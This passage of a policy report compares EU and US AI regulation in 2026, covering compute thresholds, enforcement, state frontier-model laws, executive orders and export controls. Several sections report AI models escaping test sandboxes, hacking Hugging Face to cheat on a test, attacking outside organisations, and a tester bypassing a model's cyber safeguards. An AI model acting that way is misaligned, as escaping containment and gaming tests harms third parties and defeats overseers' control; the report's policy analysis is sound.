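The 15-trillion-token model could still reach the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission counts more than the main training run. It also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), including text the provider discards. Additional computing equal to 11% of the original run would bring the model to the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider could estimate 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

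Providers can instead estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the deadline will often fall before training ends.

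### Exceptions above and below the line

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Suppose a company trains a model inefficiently, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and the result is far weaker than the leading models. The company can send the Commission the model's test results, or forecasts if training is still under way, along with details of the model's design. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

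The European Commission considers a dangerous model to be a systemic-risk model even if it has strong safeguards, so a provider cannot cite them to avoid that classification. In the Commission's view, the safeguards are how the provider complies with the Act.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of experts that advises the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing power used, test results, and how widely people use the model. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

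### Is computing power a good measure?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, sets out the main arguments for and against thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. One argument for them is that models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because computing power is expensive, a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

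But Erben and colleagues also found that the link between training compute and capability had weakened. Newer models gain much of their ability from using more computing power when they answer a question, which happens after training and does not count towards the training total. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capability from less computing power every year. Frequent updates make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

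Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, is a particular problem for the compute threshold. The guidelines let a provider leave out the computing power used to train the large model, so the small model could acquire some of the large model's dangerous capabilities while its counted compute stays well below 10^25 floating-point operations.

The threshold can also catch too many models. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a fixed threshold will cover more than that as computing gets cheaper and more companies pass it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and in the text as of July 2026 it was still 10^25. Raising it would spare developers who are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more of the small but capable models, which the Commission would then have to find and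 designate one by one.

This suggests that compute is a reasonable way to decide who must contact the regulator, but a rather poor measure of danger. The Act partly allows for this by letting providers contest the presumption and the Commission designate models, but both procedures need regulators who can judge a model's abilities themselves.

### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of systemic-risk models.

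Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties, because those duties come from the Act. Signing makes it easier to show compliance. The AI Office checks whether signatories are following the Code, while Meta, which did not sign, has to explain its own methods and is expected to compare them with the Code's measures. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright. The European Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine to recognize commitments the company has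 carried out.

Signing the Code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, so it gives companies less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Code is meant as a stopgap until standards for general-purpose models exist.

### Enforcement so far

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and can fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

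On 24 August, the AI Office formally asked model providers for information for the first time. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm had found the Office very cooperative until then, but that its tone changed and it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

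By then it had a difficult case to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

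OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this in October. According to a list relayed by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

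The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly before the end of the month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

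The Commission might not win such a case. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support that argument because they treat a model's development, sale and use as a single lifecycle. The argument would be stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, but the exemption looks like a serious obstacle if no one outside the company had used the model.

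If it does apply, the Act has a significant gap. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with some safeguards switched off, so accidents are fairly likely at this stage.

### Too slow, or too heavy?

Some critics think the EU is moving too cautiously. After the Hugging Face attack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence". Researchers and campaigners had already written to the Commission's leaders, urging them to use the new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". On that view, four months of questions without a formal case is a poor start, though the pace is fairly normal for an authority that needs evidence that will hold up in court.

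The number of staff may matter more than the will to act. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff work on the AI safety team and another 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain considers this far too few. It recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Touzet would deal with the shortage by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

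Critics on the other side say the rules burden developers. France, Germany and Italy argued something similar in 2023, and the Trump administration has attacked EU digital rules in general, accusing Brussels of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law. For systemic-risk models, compliance probably costs little compared with training. The complaint is stronger for a smaller developer whose model passes 10^23 operations and is not open source, because it has to produce the same four kinds of document as OpenAI. It would still be exempt from the safety duties, which are the most demanding part of the rules.

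Some also worry that the system depends too much on what companies choose to report. A provider estimates its own training compute, runs its own evaluations and first decides whether an incident is serious. In November 2026, Pour Demain, the Future Society and CeSIA wrote to EU leaders asking for the capacity to check such claims. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with its stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office can already evaluate a model directly, but its safety team has fewer than 40 people, so it will have to trust much of what providers report.

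## How does the United States regulate AI?

The United States has no general AI statute. Companies must comply with older, general laws that also apply to AI, and with a growing number of state laws written specifically for it. The federal government has mostly acted through the president. Since June 2026 it has had some influence over when the leading developers release their most capable models, although Congress has never passed a law on the subject.

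American states can legislate on most matters unless federal law overrides, or preempts, their laws. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can't strike down a state law, and it can't impose duties on companies unless Congress has given the president that power.

### Older laws and the agencies behind them

If a US employer uses a CV-screening tool that marks down older applicants, federal law on age discrimination applies much as it would if a manager had done the same. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex and religion. It also prohibits some practices that look neutral but exclude far more people from one group than from another, unless the employer can justify them. This "disparate impact" rule matters for AI because a biased tool usually contains no explicit instruction to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies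 to give disparate impact cases low priority, so enforcement now depends more on states and private lawsuits.

One of those lawsuits could affect the whole industry. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue claims against Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

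Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that contain AI, and the road safety regulator can order recalls of driverless cars. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker under state law, although courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

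The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

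These powers are broad, but the FTC mostly uses them after something has gone wrong. It can punish a company for misdescribing its safeguards, though a company that promises very little is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC can also act against practices that substantially injure consumers, if it can show the injury.

### California's and New York's rules for frontier developers

California and New York have gone further for the most powerful models. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict safety bill, and asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, follows their recommendations and is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

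The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft, and then follow it;
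- publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

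Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may punish safety staff for warning the authorities about a serious danger.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The law does not cover biased hiring or fake videos of politicians, however common they become.

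Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, and the law does not specify how safe a model must be. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but also gives them a reason to promise less. They can weaken a framework later as long as they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

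SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody died when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so the incident may not have been reportable. It could still have qualified, even with no one harmed, if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But SB 53 clearly covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, where the EU's powers are in doubt.

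New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text the New York State Senate published is stricter than California's in several ways.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
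| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new registration duty bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement that names its main owners and contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs, so the office can hire staff without depending entirely on the state budget. Neither state lets members of the public sue developers for breaking the transparency rules.

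The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds outside audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to that month and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. For the largest developers, these laws probably change daily work less than they change the consequences of dropping a practice they had promised to keep.

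### Colorado's experiment with high-risk rules

Colorado took an approach closer to the EU's. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205, which covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The law required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk management, impact assessments, notices to consumers and reports to the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

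When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon set up a group to revise it. Industry lobbied hard against the law, and legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in federal court to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. Both houses passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, repealing the old law before any of its duties had taken effect.

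The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments and risk management programmes and concentrates on the people affected by a decision. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions on education, jobs, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The influence must be more than trivial and affect the outcome, for example by ranking candidates.

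If a trucking company in Denver uses a CV-screening tool like the Irish firm's and a driver applies in 2027, the company must tell her about the tool, perhaps through a link on the application page. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and to tell her how to find out more. She can have factual errors such as a wrong employment date corrected, but the company does not have to correct the tool's score or prediction.

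She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn it, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the tool. This is a stronger right than an explanation alone, but the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm that rejects 20,000 applicants a year will probably argue that it can't reconsider them all.

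Developers must give their customers documentation on the tool's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The driver could still sue for discrimination under other Colorado law, and a court would divide liability between the developer and the trucking company according to fault. The two companies can't shift that liability by contract.

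The change makes the law much cheaper to follow but makes bias harder to detect. An explanation given to one driver reveals little about how the tool treats other applicants, and companies no longer have to do the impact assessments that might have shown a pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. Some of these may still influence decisions considerably, for instance by leaving out an applicant's best qualification.

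The new law may also start late, because the court's order against enforcement covers any replacement for the 2024 law until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request to block it. By the time the new law passed, xAI had signalled that it would continue the case.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump had criticised Colorado's original law by name five months before its repeal, in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected to "50 discordant" sets of state rules, arguing that they are hardest on start-ups, that some push ideological bias into models, and that some regulate activity beyond the state's borders. He asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in the meantime.

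The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list risk losing some federal broadband money, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

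The order also required the FTC to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The order's example is that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This argument seems weak for a hiring tool, whose score predicts how well someone will do a job. Changing how the tool calculates that score does not turn a true statement into a false one.

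The order's most visible legal result has been in Colorado, where the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit, according to Pillsbury (2026). The intervention added to the pressure on the state, but the repeal is hard to attribute to it because Polis had wanted to revise the law since 2024. New York still finished the RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois passed its bill soon afterwards. A court could accept the federal arguments, but until one does, the order's main effect is to make state laws riskier to pass and to rely on.

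### From a voluntary review to export controls

The administration took a different approach to the most capable models after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump withdrew a first version of an executive order on these models amid concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

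The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process with three main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
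3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Developers take part voluntarily. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

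Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

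The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department immediately require a particular company to get an export licence, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

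How well those rules fit an AI model depends on what the government is controlling. A model's parameters resemble other controlled technology, but ordinary users never receive them, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled information, though most of a model's answers would not. It is hardest to argue that merely using a model over the internet is an export, because export law has not traditionally covered foreign access to online software. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein concludes that the government's legal position was plausible, but that a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

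David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government acted as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

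OpenAI soon had a milder version of the same experience when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration completed the framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

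### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. In its view, the government decides which models need review, who gets them first and when everyone else may have them, and companies know from Anthropic's case what can happen if they refuse. The administration's June order, however, leaves participation to developers and disclaims any licensing requirement. Sacks also presented the export controls as a response to one company's refusal to fix a specific danger.

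Both sides are partly right. The Commerce Department probably did impose a literal licence requirement on Anthropic, since that is what an "is informed" letter does, but it covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI received a request, and nobody outside the negotiations can say what would have happened if it had refused. Two cases in one month do not establish that every leading model now needs approval, but they make it likely that a developer will ask the government before releasing a model that is good at hacking.

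A formal licensing system might give companies more protection, because they would know the test they had to pass and could appeal if they failed. Under the present arrangement, neither the public nor a court can easily check whether the government treats rival companies equally. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this control to favour a political party or a company in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

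There is more agreement about what should replace the arrangement. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

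### Congress and the fight over preemption

Congress has so far rejected attempts to limit state AI laws, but has made less progress on a federal law. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and later considered cutting it to five years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Republicans also dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the block "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

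The White House kept trying to limit state regulation of AI. Its framework for Congress, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. States could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI.

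On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that combined preemption with federal safety rules. Their Great American AI Act takes much of its content from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including requirements for published frameworks, model reports and incident reports within 15 days. It would require reports of some incidents even if nobody was harmed. Large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year and every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

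In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people sell and use them. The draft would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most. Trahan's office says it would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, the Washington Examiner reports in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Colorado's notices to job applicants would probably survive, because they concern use. But many state laws regulate both development and use. For example, if a state requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers, a company might have to retrain its model to comply. A court would then have to decide whether the law regulates use or development.

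Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft, for different reasons. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

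In July, Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its supporters. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors also want uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

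Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Two weeks after the vote, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the latest proposal, an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and it would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

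The parties now agree to a fair extent on safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, but preemption is harder to settle. Trump wants a federal law that overrides state laws and could veto one that does not, while a bill with broad preemption could lose the votes of members who want states to keep their own protections. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

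## How do the two approaches compare in practice?

The difference between the two approaches depends on the product. The EU requires much more of a CV-screening tool before sale than any American state does. The two systems are closer on the most capable models, and in 2026 it was the US government that cut off users' access to such models.

### A CV-screening tool in three places

Suppose the Irish software firm starts selling its tool in January 2028 in Germany, in Colorado and in an American state with no AI law. By then the EU's high-risk duties will apply. Colorado's new law should apply too, unless the court case over it is still unresolved.

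| | Germany | Colorado | State with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale or use | Provider tests for bias, writes a technical file, does its own conformity assessment and registers the tool | Developer gives employers documentation; employer tells applicants about the tool | Nothing specific to AI |
| Who can stop it | Market surveillance authority; works council, at its own company | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, in a discrimination case |
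| What a rejected applicant can do | Ask for an explanation, complain to the authority, sue for discrimination | Get an explanation, correct errors, ask for human review, sue for discrimination | Sue for discrimination |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) | $20,000 per violation | No AI fine; lost wages, plus damages if the discrimination was intentional |
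| Can the firm know in advance? | Yes on whether the duties apply, less on how good the tool must be | Largely | Only roughly |

Only Germany requires a check for bias before the tool goes on sale, although the firm does the check itself. Under German labour law, a company also needs its works council, which represents employees, to approve its guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. A works council may therefore be able to keep the tool out of its company even though the tool is legal.

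The law firm Goodwin argues in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* that companies in Colorado may still test for discrimination even though the law doesn't require it. A developer is liable for its share of a discrimination claim when the employer used the tool as intended, so both the developer and the employer will want test results to show a court. This seems right, but the incentive depends on the threat of a lawsuit.

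In a US state with no AI law, nobody has to tell a job applicant that software scored her application. If she finds out and can show that the tool rejects far more women than men without good reason, a federal court can award her lost wages or the job. It can add damages only if the discrimination was intentional, and for sex discrimination these damages are capped at $300,000 per person. German law is not obviously more generous, since it limits compensation to three months' pay for an applicant who would not have got the job anyway.

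American applicants can sue together, however. In May 2025, the judge in the Workday case provisionally let it proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Losing a case of that size could cost a software company more than a fine under the AI Act.

A small firm can also face a higher maximum fine in Colorado than in the EU. For a firm like the start-up in the earlier example, the EU maximum is €120,000. Colorado's limit is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and the state's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately. A Denver employer that failed to tell 300 applicants about the tool could in theory owe $6 million. The usual 60 days to fix a violation would not protect the employer if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

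The Irish firm's tool is clearly high-risk in the EU because it scores people. Providers of borderline products have had less guidance, although the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has now issued draft guidelines on classification. The Act sets no numerical limit on how far results may differ between groups. American employers have had a rough threshold since 1978, when federal guidelines began treating a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. A tool that selected 30% of men and 21% of women would fall below this threshold, because 21 is 70% of 30. Courts can depart from this rule of thumb, so meeting it does not guarantee that a tool is lawful.

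### A new frontier model

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $20 billion finishes a model in December 2026. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model is very good at hacking.

| | EU | California | Federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission, prepare documentation, assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Nothing compulsory; the company may give the government up to 30 days' access |
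| Who can stop it | The Commission | Nobody directly under SB 53 | The Commerce Department, by requiring an export licence |
| What a person harmed can do | Complain to the AI Office; sue under national liability law | Sue under general state law | Nothing under the framework itself |
| Largest penalty | $600 million (3% of turnover) | $1 million per violation | None for declining; heavy penalties for breaking export controls |
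| Can the company know in advance? | Yes on whether the duties apply, partly on what is enough | Largely | Hardly at all |

The company can release the model in the EU and California without prior approval, and in both places it first decides for itself whether it has done enough. But the Commission can reject that decision, and the EU's maximum fine is 600 times California's maximum per violation.

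SB 53 ought to be the easiest of the three systems to predict, because each company writes the rules it has to follow, but there has still been a dispute about what OpenAI's rules meant. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

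The federal framework is the hardest to plan for because both the tests and the framework itself are secret. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order never defines the "trusted partners" who get a model early, or says how long their access may remain exclusive. In theory, a model could stay with those partners indefinitely if its developer consented. According to Just Security, leading companies might consent because the arrangement could protect them from smaller rivals.

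A company that declines to take part risks export controls. In June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence to distribute two models "to all destinations worldwide", according to a New York Times report quoted in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. Breaking export controls can bring a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or up to 20 years in prison if the violation is wilful. For most companies, losing the revenue from a new model would be the more realistic worry.

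The EU is moving closer to the American reliance on lawsuits for people harmed by a model. A new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, though they still have to show a defect. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so it wouldn't help the rejected driver.

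### Does the EU regulate while the US does not?

Both the EU and the United States regulate AI, although people often say that only the EU does. Before the CV-screening tool is sold, the EU regulates it and the United States largely does not, but US regulation does apply after sale. The US government also restricted two of Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in June 2026, which took them offline for customers everywhere. The EU had not taken any model offline by 6 December.

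The comparison is slightly unfair because the Commission had held its enforcement powers only since August. European authorities have also interrupted an AI service before. Italy's data protection authority, acting under the GDPR, forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, overlooked this case when it called the June action the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

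The Hugging Face hack allows a more direct comparison, because regulators on both continents had to respond to it. California's law, SB 53, turned out not to cover it. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

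The state's attorney general nevertheless announced an investigation, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI, and the AI Office sent formal questions. All three were seeking information after the event, and the AI Act had not yet produced a visibly tougher response than older American legal powers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

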